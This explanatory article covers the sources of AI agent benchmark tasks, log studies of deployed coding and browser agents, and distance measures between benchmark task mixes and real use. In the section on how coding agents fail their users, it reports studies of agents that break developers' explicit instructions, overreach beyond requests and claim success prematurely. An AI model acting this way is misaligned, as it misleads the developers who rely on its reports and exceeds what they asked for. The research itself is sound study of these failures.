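# Where agent benchmark tasks come from, and what each source misses

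## What are the four kinds of task source?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Every agent attempts the same tasks in the same environment, and its score is usually the percentage it completes correctly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that decisions about funding, regulation and safety spending increasingly depend on these scores.

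Agent benchmark tasks come from four kinds of source, usually called authored, public-artifact-derived, simulated and curated. Researchers write authored tasks for the test, convert public-artifact-derived tasks from material that is already public, build simulated tasks around an imitation of a website or an office, and pick curated tasks out of a larger collection. None of the four necessarily starts from deployed use, meaning what people ask agents to do in ordinary work and what happens when they ask.

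### The parts of a task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) defines an agentic benchmark as one in which an agent gets tools and must complete a task in a particular environment. Such a task has three parts. The instruction is the text that describes what the agent must do. The environment is everything the agent can observe or affect during the task, including files, software, services and sometimes people. The verifier is the program, rubric or judge that determines whether the agent succeeded.

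Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, write this down compactly. Their benchmark consists of tasks reconstructed from real work sessions with OpenClaw, a software system for running agents, and each task has the form

b = (x, E₀, V, m)

where x is the instruction, E₀ the state of the workspace at the start, V the verifier, and m a record of the task's category. The agent reads x, changes the workspace step by step and leaves it in some final state, which V then inspects. What the agent says about its own work need not count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking; the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

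Verifiers differ in the evidence they use. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a second model plays the customer, the verifier gets the messages and the database before and after the conversation, according to *Veritas* (2026). *Veritas* presents a system for writing new verifiers for existing benchmark tasks. This is possible because the verifier can be replaced without changing the instruction or the environment.

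The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, context and limits. Anthropic calls this the agent harness to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests and adds up the grades. Strictly speaking, the harness is part of the agent and not the task, and *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, classifies it that way. But the harness still affects the score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 general tasks. With the model GLM-5.3, the share of tasks earning full credit was 13.5 percentage points higher in the OpenCode harness than in Codex. A benchmark score therefore describes a model and a harness together.

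### One example of each kind

An authored task is one that someone wrote for the benchmark. GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, has 466 of them. One of the easier questions asks for the enrollment figure that the US National Institutes of Health website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients; the answer is 90. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reports that a human annotator wrote each question and its answer, and two more annotators then answered it independently to check that only one answer was possible.

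A public-artifact-derived task starts as something people published for purposes other than benchmarking. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue text becomes the instruction, the code before the fix becomes the environment, and the tests that accompanied the developers' fix go into the verifier. The 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects.

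A simulated environment is a resettable copy or imitation of a website, company, computer or service. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) has its own online shop, discussion forum, code-hosting site and store-management system, plus a map and a copy of Wikipedia. In one task, the agent has to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums and put it in a file in a code repository. After each run, the evaluators can return the sites to their exact starting state, which they could not do with the live web.

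A curated set consists of tasks from a larger pool that someone selected, filtered or repaired by stated criteria. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as 500 SWE-bench tasks that had passed a review by professional software developers. OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

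### Why the kinds overlap

A benchmark can combine more than one of the four kinds of source. WebArena counts as simulated because of its websites, but its instructions are authored. Annotators explored the sites and wrote 241 templates, with a ChatGPT prompt available for inspiration, then filled in the blanks to get 812 tasks. The products, posts and repositories on the sites are sampled from the sites' real counterparts. Zhou and colleagues chose which kinds of site to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picking the four most prominent categories.

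"Curated" fits the scheme worst, because curators work on tasks that already came from another source. Every instruction in SWE-bench Verified is still a GitHub issue, and every test still comes from the project's developers. SWE-bench Lite takes 300 relatively self-contained tasks from the same pool to make testing cheaper and less daunting, while Verified tries to remove tasks that no agent could fairly solve. SWE-bench Verified Mini is a random draw of 50 of Verified's 500 tasks. Authored tasks are curated too. GAIA kept 68% of its questions as written during validation and corrected or dropped the rest.

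Some benchmarks take different tasks from different sources. Of the 300 tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), 250 are original and 50 come from six earlier benchmarks, with their prompts and scoring criteria unchanged. Other benchmarks combine several sources in a single task. Harness-Bench takes a task's objective from logs of real users, its procedure and business rules from public descriptions of workflows, and its materials from existing documents, repositories and datasets.

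Asking about the origin of each part is therefore more informative. The table lists these origins for eight benchmarks, including two not yet described. OSWorld sets tasks in ordinary desktop applications, and GDPval is a collection of professional assignments.

| Benchmark | Instruction | Environment | Verifier | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Authored by annotators | Live web and attached files | Near-exact match with the annotator's answer | Mialon and colleagues |
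| SWE-bench | GitHub issue | Snapshot of the public repository | The project's own tests | Jimenez and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | GitHub issue | Snapshot of the public repository | The project's own tests | OpenAI |
| WebArena | Authored from templates | Simulated sites holding real data | Reference answers, state checks, a model judge for loosely worded answers | Zhou and colleagues |
| OSWorld | Request built around desktop workflows | Resettable desktop | Scripts that inspect files, settings and databases | Xu and colleagues; Anthropic |
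| τ²-bench | Authored scenario, voiced by a simulated user | Simulated customer-service system | Checks on the messages and the database | Anthropic; *Veritas* |
| GDPval | Authored by occupational experts | Reference materials supplied with the request | Expert graders, often replaced by a model | Xu and colleagues; Kapoor and colleagues |
| RealClawBench | Real user's request, rewritten to stand alone | Workspace rebuilt from the session | Program written for the task | Lv and colleagues |

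The rows for SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified are identical, as they should be if curation doesn't count as a source of tasks. GDPval shows that the verifier can change while the tasks stay the same. It was designed to be graded by human experts, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that published results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model.

### Two classifications compared

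The four-way list comes from one sentence in the related-work section of the RealClawBench paper, which describes the sources of existing agent benchmarks as largely authored, public-artifact-derived, simulated or curated. The sentence does not define these terms. The paper's introduction has a three-way version (authored tasks, public artifacts, curated environments) that does not list simulation separately. A rough sorting was enough for Lv and colleagues, who wanted to contrast existing benchmarks with their own tasks from real sessions.

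Xu and colleagues sort more deliberately. Their survey distinguishes four ways of constructing tasks:

- expert-designed and curated tasks, such as GAIA;
- tasks from real requests and existing collections, such as SWE-bench and SpreadsheetBench, which uses spreadsheet problems that people posted in online forums;
- tasks built around applications and execution environments, such as WebArena and OSWorld;
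- tasks built from professional activities and workspaces, such as GDPval and TheAgentCompany, which simulates the services of a business.

The survey's first three categories correspond fairly well to authored, public-artifact-derived and simulated, though it counts curation as part of expert design. The fourth has no counterpart in the RealClawBench list and groups tasks more by type of work than by origin. Sorted by origin, its two examples would fall into different categories, because experts wrote GDPval's assignments and TheAgentCompany relies on a simulated company. The survey's categories also overlap; for example, it puts one computer-aided-design benchmark under expert design, although some of that benchmark's requests came from online forums.

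The survey adds that expert-designed tasks have the most precisely stated requirements, while workspace tasks reproduce the most of a real assignment but usually cost more to build and check.

Neither scheme has a separate category for tasks written by a model. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 255 desktop tasks, of which 102 come from earlier benchmarks. An AI agent produced the instruction, reference solution and verifier for each of the other 153. These are authored tasks by the definition above, but a model's tendencies and omissions may differ from a human annotator's.

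### What the origin settles

Where each part of a task comes from limits what that part can contain. WebArena has no bank or airline site, so it cannot include requests that need one, however common they are. Its annotators also followed instructions to be creative and go beyond common tasks such as opening an account, so the mix of requests reflects those instructions rather than how often people do each thing online. GAIA has no tasks that require uploading files, posting comments or booking meetings, because attempting them on the live web risks spamming real sites. SWE-bench uses tests from the developers' fix as its success criterion, so it cannot include requests that have no such tests.

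*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a company applying a benchmark result to its own agent product has to show that the result transfers, because the tasks, simulated users, tools and success criteria of WebArena, SWE-bench and τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-bench) may not match the product's. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) raises the same concern by distinguishing internal from external validity. A benchmark can have internal validity, meaning that its scores reflect the capability it is meant to measure, without external validity, meaning that the capability carries over to deployment.

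There is a respectable case that benchmark tasks don't always need to represent everyday use. Critics in psychology had long complained that laboratory experiments were artificial. Douglas Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experimenters never meant to generalize to daily life. An artificial finding can show what can occur, even if it rarely does. Similarly, if a benchmark is meant to find the limits of an agent's capability, it makes sense to choose rare, hard tasks, since a faithful sample of everyday requests might consist mostly of things every agent can already do. Anthropic gives similar advice for what it calls capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate and target tasks the agent struggles with.

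Kapoor and colleagues sharpen the distinction by separating average performance from the upper bound, which is the best an agent can do with ample resources and some help past incidental obstacles. Their agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. It doesn't matter how often people ask for such a task if the aim is early warning of what agents will soon be able to do at scale.

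This defense holds for claims about what an agent can do, but not for claims about how reliably it will do it for an ordinary user. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that a single success may tell little about a typical attempt. They also doubt that conventional benchmarks are good at finding upper bounds, because running hundreds of tasks limits the budget for each one. Benchmark designers have generally made claims about use as well as capability. Zhou and colleagues describe WebArena's tasks as emulating what people routinely do on the internet, and Mialon and colleagues say that GAIA's questions aim to reflect realistic uses of assistants. Checking such claims requires evidence of what users ask for.

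## What happens when people use deployed agents?

Most evidence about deployed use comes from session logs, which record what a person typed and what the agent did in response. A session is one continuous exchange made up of turns. Each turn starts with a prompt from the user and ends when the agent hands control back. The companies that sell agents have the largest collections of logs but usually publish only statistics about them. Researchers have assembled smaller public collections, mostly of programming sessions.

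### What programmers ask for

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset of sessions with coding agents. The sessions come from developers who chose to log them with a tool from the company Entire.io, which saves the transcripts in the project's repository. The tool links each transcript to a commit (a saved set of changes to the project) and works out which committed lines the agent wrote. As of September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories and 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other researchers have already turned some of the sessions into benchmark tasks.

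Language models labeled the prompts and sessions. To choose a model for each kind of label, two of the paper's authors first agreed on definitions using ten examples, then labeled 90 more independently and settled their disagreements, which gave them 100 reference labels. The two agreed with each other 94% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback, meaning that it corrected or rejected the agent's work or reported a failure. The model they chose for pushback, the small and cheap Qwen3.5-9B, matched the reference labels 79% of the time. SWE-chat's pushback figures are therefore rough estimates, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the model-generated labels at face value.

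The most common specific intent was to understand existing code or behavior, at 18.2% of prompts. Operations in the version-control system git followed at 12.6%, then creating new code and debugging at 12.1% each. Another 31.5% of prompts fit none of the categories, partly because the model labeled each prompt without the conversation around it. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls, and file edits made up 14%.

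Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and classifies each by its main purpose. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code accounted for 56% of sessions, operating software for 17%, planning or exploring for 14%, and data analysis or prose for 13%. These shares aren't directly comparable with those in SWE-chat, where understanding code looks more important, because the units differ. A session whose purpose is to fix a bug can contain several questions about how the code works.

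The mix also changed quickly. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. Requests grew larger too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks people gave to Codex, OpenAI's agent. The share of individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A benchmark that matched deployed use in late 2025 could have been badly out of date by the following summer.

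### How a session unfolds

A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic. SWE-chat averages almost 13 prompts per session, though a minority of very long sessions can raise an average considerably. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message of a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over most of a job first and then refine it.

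Baumann and colleagues sorted users into types by their behavior over a whole session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects details of how the agent pursues it. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" revise the goal itself. Even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, nitpickers were the largest group, at 36.7%. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of those sessions and 8.0% of the others. The user-type labels matched the human reference only 69% of the time, so small differences between groups are unreliable.

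Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Both figures cover only the Claude Code sessions, and neither varied much with how much of the code the agent wrote. The 45.7% is not an error rate, because the labeling model was told to count a prompt as a correction if the user supplied missing context or changed the requirements partway through, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Most sessions also ended reasonably well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 when another model rated their success from 0 to 100, so correction seems to be an ordinary part of successful work with an agent.

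It is less clear whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. In SWE-chat, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed 500,000 sessions, found that the agent paused more often than users interrupted it. The two analyses may define a pause differently. SWE-chat's example of a pause is a call to Claude Code's dedicated question tool, so its count may leave out questions asked in ordinary text. Anthropic also found that people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step and interrupt when something needs redirecting, so a higher interruption rate can reflect a more practiced user rather than a worse agent.

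Another measure of usefulness is how much of an agent's code people keep. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into a commit. People deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some. This estimate uses the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match unambiguously to committed code. Deleted code might have come back in another form, so they checked 100 deletions by hand and found no trace of the code in 92 of them. The survival figure was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026. The two figures describe different populations, because the dataset more than tripled in size and its share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%, but agents may also have improved.

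### What goes wrong between developers and agents

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the disagreements. They analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of the sessions, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent. The new study does add many sessions from agents built into code editors, which SWE-chat largely lacks.

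Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer visibly objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted candidate episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded candidates that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The table gives the share of episodes in each category. An episode can belong to more than one.

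| Category | What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misstated the status of its work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
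| Wrong diagnosis | Misread the code or the state of the system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Went beyond what the developer asked for | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Incorrect code, the problem benchmark tests are best at catching, was only the fourth most common. Agents much more often ignored a restriction or did something reasonable that the developer didn't want. One agent, asked to allow empty values in a single database column, produced a full migration workflow. Another took a request for pagination to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Inaccurate self-reports were typically premature claims of success, such as saying that a feature worked just before the developer reported that it didn't.

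Tang and colleagues found 0.051 of these episodes per user turn on the command line and 0.132 in editors, whereas users in SWE-chat pushed back in almost half of turns. A single episode can span several objections, and a user who supplies new information may have no complaint about the agent. The filtering was also strict. The measured frequency of friction in deployed use therefore depends heavily on how friction is defined.

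In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code. It is harder to study how the problems were fixed, because only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.5% of those 1,504 cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3.0%. The last figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves in general, because an agent that notices its own mistake before the developer objects will rarely produce an episode by this definition.

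Episodes per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes, while faulty implementations and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more effectively than it rewards following a developer's restrictions or reporting honestly. Their data can't confirm this, since the agents, users and tasks all changed at the same time.

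### Evidence from outside coding

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The rest were spread across fields such as customer service, sales and finance, none of which made up more than a few percent. The sample counts tool calls rather than tasks, so it gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, such as coding. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions or reliably distinguish real use from tests, so it cannot tell from the sample how users responded to the results.

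Studies of individual products show more clearly what people ask agents to do. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified all the agent requests that 100,000 users of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, made from July to October 2025. Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. People made 55% of requests for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%, though Comet had a special rollout to university students, which may have raised that figure.

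People use office agents for a different mix of tasks. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* draws on 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. The largest category was business processes and operations, which includes jobs like gathering scattered updates in one place. According to the news site The Decoder, this category and text-based work together made up about half of all use, and software development only a small share. Codex is moving in the same direction. Johnston and colleagues found that its use was growing faster among people who aren't mainly developers than among developers.

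Requests to general-purpose agents also tend to combine several tasks. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared Perplexity's agent, Computer, with its search product. Requests to Computer more often contained several interdependent subtasks and more often crossed occupational boundaries. When users started sessions in both products with nearly identical requests, Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session and Search for about half a minute.

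There is much less evidence about what happens after the request. The Comet study measures who uses the agent, how much and for what, but not whether the agent did the job. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) does observe people using agents, but only 31 of them. Each tried two tasks with one of two commercial agents, Operator or Manus, while thinking aloud. The researchers chose the tasks, and all the participants were new to such agents. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analyzes 153 session logs from a workshop where biology curators used Claude Code, and finds recognizable failures in 49% of them, though some of the logged work consisted of workshop exercises. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing usage research focuses on platforms based in the United States, with little evidence from Chinese or other platforms.

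### Who is missing from the logs

SWE-chat and SpecStory cover people who chose to log and publish their sessions. They are probably early adopters who are comfortable with others reading their prompts. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from a single repository, which belongs to Entire.io, the maker of the logging tool. Closed-source companies are absent, which could bias the results in either direction. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents might do worse on undocumented old code inside companies, or better on well-organized internal libraries.

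Company data fill only part of this gap. The Codex study includes business accounts in its breakdown of tasks, but it estimates task size only from individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. The Comet study excludes enterprise customers, people who opted out of data retention and anything done in incognito mode. Anthropic's study of expertise leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person taking part, though this is a substantial share of activity. All of these studies rely mostly on automated classifiers to read the sessions, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions to check the results.

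Abandoned sessions are a more predictable source of bias. If a developer gives up and discards everything the agent did, Entire.io's tool never publishes the log. The average success rating in SWE-chat is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would drop to 51.2 if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and were scored zero. Nobody knows the real share, but the missing sessions probably come disproportionately from beginners. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without a line of code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

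*AgentLogs* (2026) describes a dataset that does include failed sessions. It covers agents that run on GitHub's own servers, almost always GitHub's Copilot, and records 28.5 million tool calls from May 2025 to September 2026. But it does not collect commits, so it cannot replace SWE-chat as evidence of what people keep, and it also covers only public repositories. No log records when a developer fixes a small mistake by hand without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide minor coding errors in particular, so faulty implementation may be more common than their table shows.

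### What to look for in a benchmark

For all these gaps, the logs point to seven properties of deployed use that a benchmark might include or leave out:

- Underspecified requests leave out information that the agent needs in order to satisfy the user. Tang and colleagues traced 15.4% of misalignment episodes to unclear or incomplete instructions, and 13% of the occasions on which Claude Code stopped itself were to clarify such a request.
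- Requirements that change during the work are less common. They account for 5% of the reasons people gave Claude Code for interrupting it, as classified by Anthropic.
- Existing local state includes the files, history and house rules already in place when the agent arrives. In 11.1% of episodes the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project. Some Codex users write their team's procedures into reusable instructions called custom skills, which an agent in a fresh test environment would not have.
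- Non-coding requests range from email and shopping to course exercises. Even a coding benchmark should have some requests whose proper result is an explanation and not a change to the code.
- Correction by the user requires the task to continue after the agent's first attempt. It also matters whether corrections last: in the data of Tang and colleagues, a session with misalignment was followed by another in the same repository 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any.
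- Private services need a login or special permission. Missing credentials or access caused 12% of Claude Code's own stops. On Comet, managing accounts made up 7% of requests, and the five most-used sites covered only 28% of them, so copying a handful of popular sites would miss most of this work.
- Effects on third parties include emails to customers and changes to live systems. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of API tool calls to be irreversible. Tang and colleagues found just 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, five of them affecting systems outside the project. A random sample of a few hundred sessions would probably contain no such case, so a benchmark that is meant to cover them has to include them deliberately.

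## How can the distance from deployed use be measured?

The most direct method is to sort real sessions and benchmark tasks into the same categories and compare the shares. Lv and colleagues did this for several well-known benchmarks, using OpenClaw logs as the reference. Other researchers compare benchmark tasks with the work people do in their jobs, whether or not anyone currently asks agents to do it. The number each method produces depends heavily on the choice of reference and categories.

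### Comparing two mixes of tasks

Let p(c) be the share of deployed sessions in category c, and q(c) the share of a benchmark's tasks in the same category. The total variation distance (TV) adds up the differences and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

TV, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the benchmark's tasks that would have to move to another category for the two mixes to match. The formula halves the sum because each move corrects two categories, one with too many tasks and one with too few.

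The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both mixes with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ p(c) log₂[p(c)/m(c)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It becomes infinite when applied directly to P and Q if users ask for something the benchmark lacks entirely. Comparing P and Q each with their average avoids this.

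With base-2 logarithms, JSD lies between 0 and 1 bit. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to draw a real session or a benchmark task, then tells you only the category of what they drew. JSD is the average amount of information the category gives you about which of the two it was. At 0, knowing the category doesn't help you tell, and at 1, you can always tell from the category.

In an invented example, users ask for bug fixes in 50% of sessions, explanations of code in 30% and help with email in 20%. In a benchmark, 90% of the tasks are bug fixes, 10% are explanations of code and none involve email.

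- The shares differ by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so TV = ½ × 0.8 = 0.40.
- The average mix is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). KL(P‖M) is about 0.133 and KL(Q‖M) about 0.226, so JSD is about 0.18 bits.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.18 and the total variation distance (TV) of 0.40 measure the same mismatch. JSD is never larger than TV, so its lower value here does not mean the mismatch is smaller.

The measured distance depends on how tasks are categorized. If we merge bug fixes and email into one category, "requests for action", the shares become 70% and 30% for users, and 90% and 10% for the benchmark. TV falls to 0.20 and JSD to about 0.05, although no task has changed, and the merged category hides the benchmark's lack of email tasks. Merging categories can never increase either measure, so a coarse scheme tends to make a benchmark look closer to deployed use. Distances are comparable only if they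 are computed with the same scheme.

### RealClawBench's comparison

Lv and colleagues used 76,155 OpenClaw sessions in which the agent had tools available, the same sessions from which they built RealClawBench. They then repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions, which contributed none of the benchmark's 281 tasks. The table shows the main results. Its last column is a separate score for the wording of the instructions, explained below.

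| Benchmark | JSD, original sessions | TV, original sessions | JSD, later sessions | TV, later sessions | Intent score (0–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.271 | 0.120 | 0.263 | 6.37 |
| WildClawBench | 0.283 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 0.427 | – |
| Claw-Eval | 0.335 | 0.538 | 0.402 | 0.621 | 3.20 |
| WorkArena | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0.710 | 0.871 | – |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.804 | 0.640 | 0.823 | 3.85 |
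| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.971 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 4.73 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.38 |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| GAIA | – | – | – | – | 0.95 |

About 80% of SWE-bench's tasks would have to move to another category to match the original sessions, compared with 27% of RealClawBench's. WildClawBench and Claw-Eval, which were also designed around OpenClaw, are the next closest. More surprisingly, Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, is farther away than WorkArena, which tests agents on web-based business software, even though OpenClaw is largely a tool for working with files and commands. The result is hard to check because the paper's appendix gives the procedure but doesn't list the shared categories.

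A value of 1.000 means that the benchmark and the sessions have no category in common. Lv and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the tasks unrealistic, since they designed the categories for OpenClaw. People do ask agents to shop online, as in WebArena. WebArena would presumably overlap with deployed use if it were measured against, for example, the logs of Perplexity's browser. Both measures also have a maximum of 1, so a benchmark that narrowly misses the reference categories gets the same value as one that has nothing to do with them.

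A second figure in the same paper illustrates how the choice of categories affects the JSD. Lv and colleagues report a JSD of 0.029 between RealClawBench and the same 76,155 sessions, one-fifth of the 0.146 in the table, when checking whether their filtering distorted the mix of tasks. The smaller figure uses five broad task types, such as file creation and code fixing. A finer set of categories would explain the larger figure, although the paper does not discuss the difference. Both figures are correct, but anyone quoting one should say which categories it uses.

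### One employer, two periods

All the sessions came from employees doing their ordinary work at the organization that runs this OpenClaw deployment, so the table measures distance from one workforce's use of one product. Students, freelancers and customers of other companies might ask for quite different things.

RealClawBench was sampled to match the original sessions, so it should match them better than benchmarks made for other purposes do. The later sessions are a reasonable answer to the objection that this comparison is circular. RealClawBench is still the closest benchmark to them, and its JSD falls slightly, from 0.146 to 0.120, so its lead can't be an artifact of comparing tasks with the records they came from.

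But the later sessions come from the same organization and product, and Lv and colleagues sorted them into the same categories. Once automated messages and other noise were removed, the two periods' mixes of task types differed by a JSD of only 0.0135, so a benchmark that matched the first period was almost bound to match the second. The comparison shows that the match lasted for a while, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would match other people's use.

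In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of JetBrains, a programming software company, analyzed 4,782 sessions in which developers used an agent inside the company's code editors. An open-weight language model assigned each of roughly 14,000 user messages to one of 16 types, such as bug fix, planning or code review.

New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but about 45% of messages in the JetBrains sessions. Developers in those sessions also asked for explanations, plans and reviews, or for commands to be run, and often switched between types of request during a session.

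Slinko and colleagues then applied the same classifier to three public collections of coding sessions. SpecStory's exported chats were the most similar to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. SWE-chat was mostly execution and planning, while DataClaw, a collection of sessions that users shared voluntarily, consisted largely of short operational requests. Because use varied this much even among programmers, a workforce using OpenClaw can't be assumed to represent agent users in general.

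They propose naming the target before measuring the distance. A target consists of a group of users, a product, a rule for which sessions count and a measurement period. The rule for sessions is easy to overlook. In the JetBrains data, 50.9% of sessions contain a single user message, but Slinko and colleagues target only the 33% with at least three. That cutoff makes sense for a study of interactive agents, but a different one would produce a different mix.

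They also measure more than the mix of requests. Their TaskFlow Alignment Score compares the length of sessions, the types of messages and the transitions from one type to the next. For each of the three, it takes 1 minus the JSD, then combines the results as a geometric mean on a scale from 0 to 100:

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^⅓

where S_L, S_T and S_R are the similarities in length, type and transitions. SWE-Bench Pro in its original form scores 0. Each of its tasks is a single message, the target contains only sessions with three or more, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Like a JSD of 1.000, this follows largely from how the reference was defined, which is a good reason to publish the components along with the total.

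The classifier adds some uncertainty. Three language models labeled the same 100 sessions, and pairs of them agreed on 76.1% of labels on average. Slinko and colleagues have no human-labeled test set, so they can measure how consistent the labels are but not how accurate. Labeling errors could make two populations look more or less alike than they are, depending on which types the model confuses.

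### What the text signals reward

A benchmark might have the right categories but phrase its requests in ways that users never would. The intent score in the table is meant to capture some of this. Lv and colleagues wrote fixed text patterns for eight signals and checked whether each instruction matches them:

- **Request:** the instruction asks the agent to do something, such as create, fix or inspect.
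- **Workspace:** it names an existing project, folder or path.
- **Artifact:** it involves a concrete file or other product.
- **Constraint:** it sets a limit or requirement, such as a format, a version or a forbidden action.
- **Procedure:** it gives at least two steps.
- **Execution:** it requires running something, such as a command, test or installation.
- **State:** it depends on something already present in the workspace or conversation.
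- **Completion:** it gives an observable sign that the work is finished, such as passing tests.

A benchmark's intent score is the average number of distinct signals per instruction, from 0 to 8. RealClawBench scores 6.37. The artifact signal appears in 96.8% of its instructions and the constraint signal in 91.8%. For SWE-bench, both percentages are 42.3%.

The patterns detect only what the instruction states explicitly. Every SWE-bench task takes place in an existing code repository, but only 16.0% of the instructions match the workspace signal, because the agent finds the repository in its environment and the issue text doesn't need to name it. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the signals measure explicit grounding in the text rather than a user's underlying intent.

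This gives RealClawBench an advantage that has little to do with realism, because its instructions are rewritten from what users typed, with references to earlier conversation filled in. One task is to write a script that produces an animated math lesson. Its instructions specify the exact output path, seven named scenes and the video's dimensions in pixels. Some of this detail may come from the user, but the original sessions are private, so outsiders can't tell how much.

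Real requests are often short. In the JetBrains sessions, first messages averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, which leaves little room for paths, steps and stopping conditions. A benchmark that kept its users' underspecified requests would therefore get a lower intent score.

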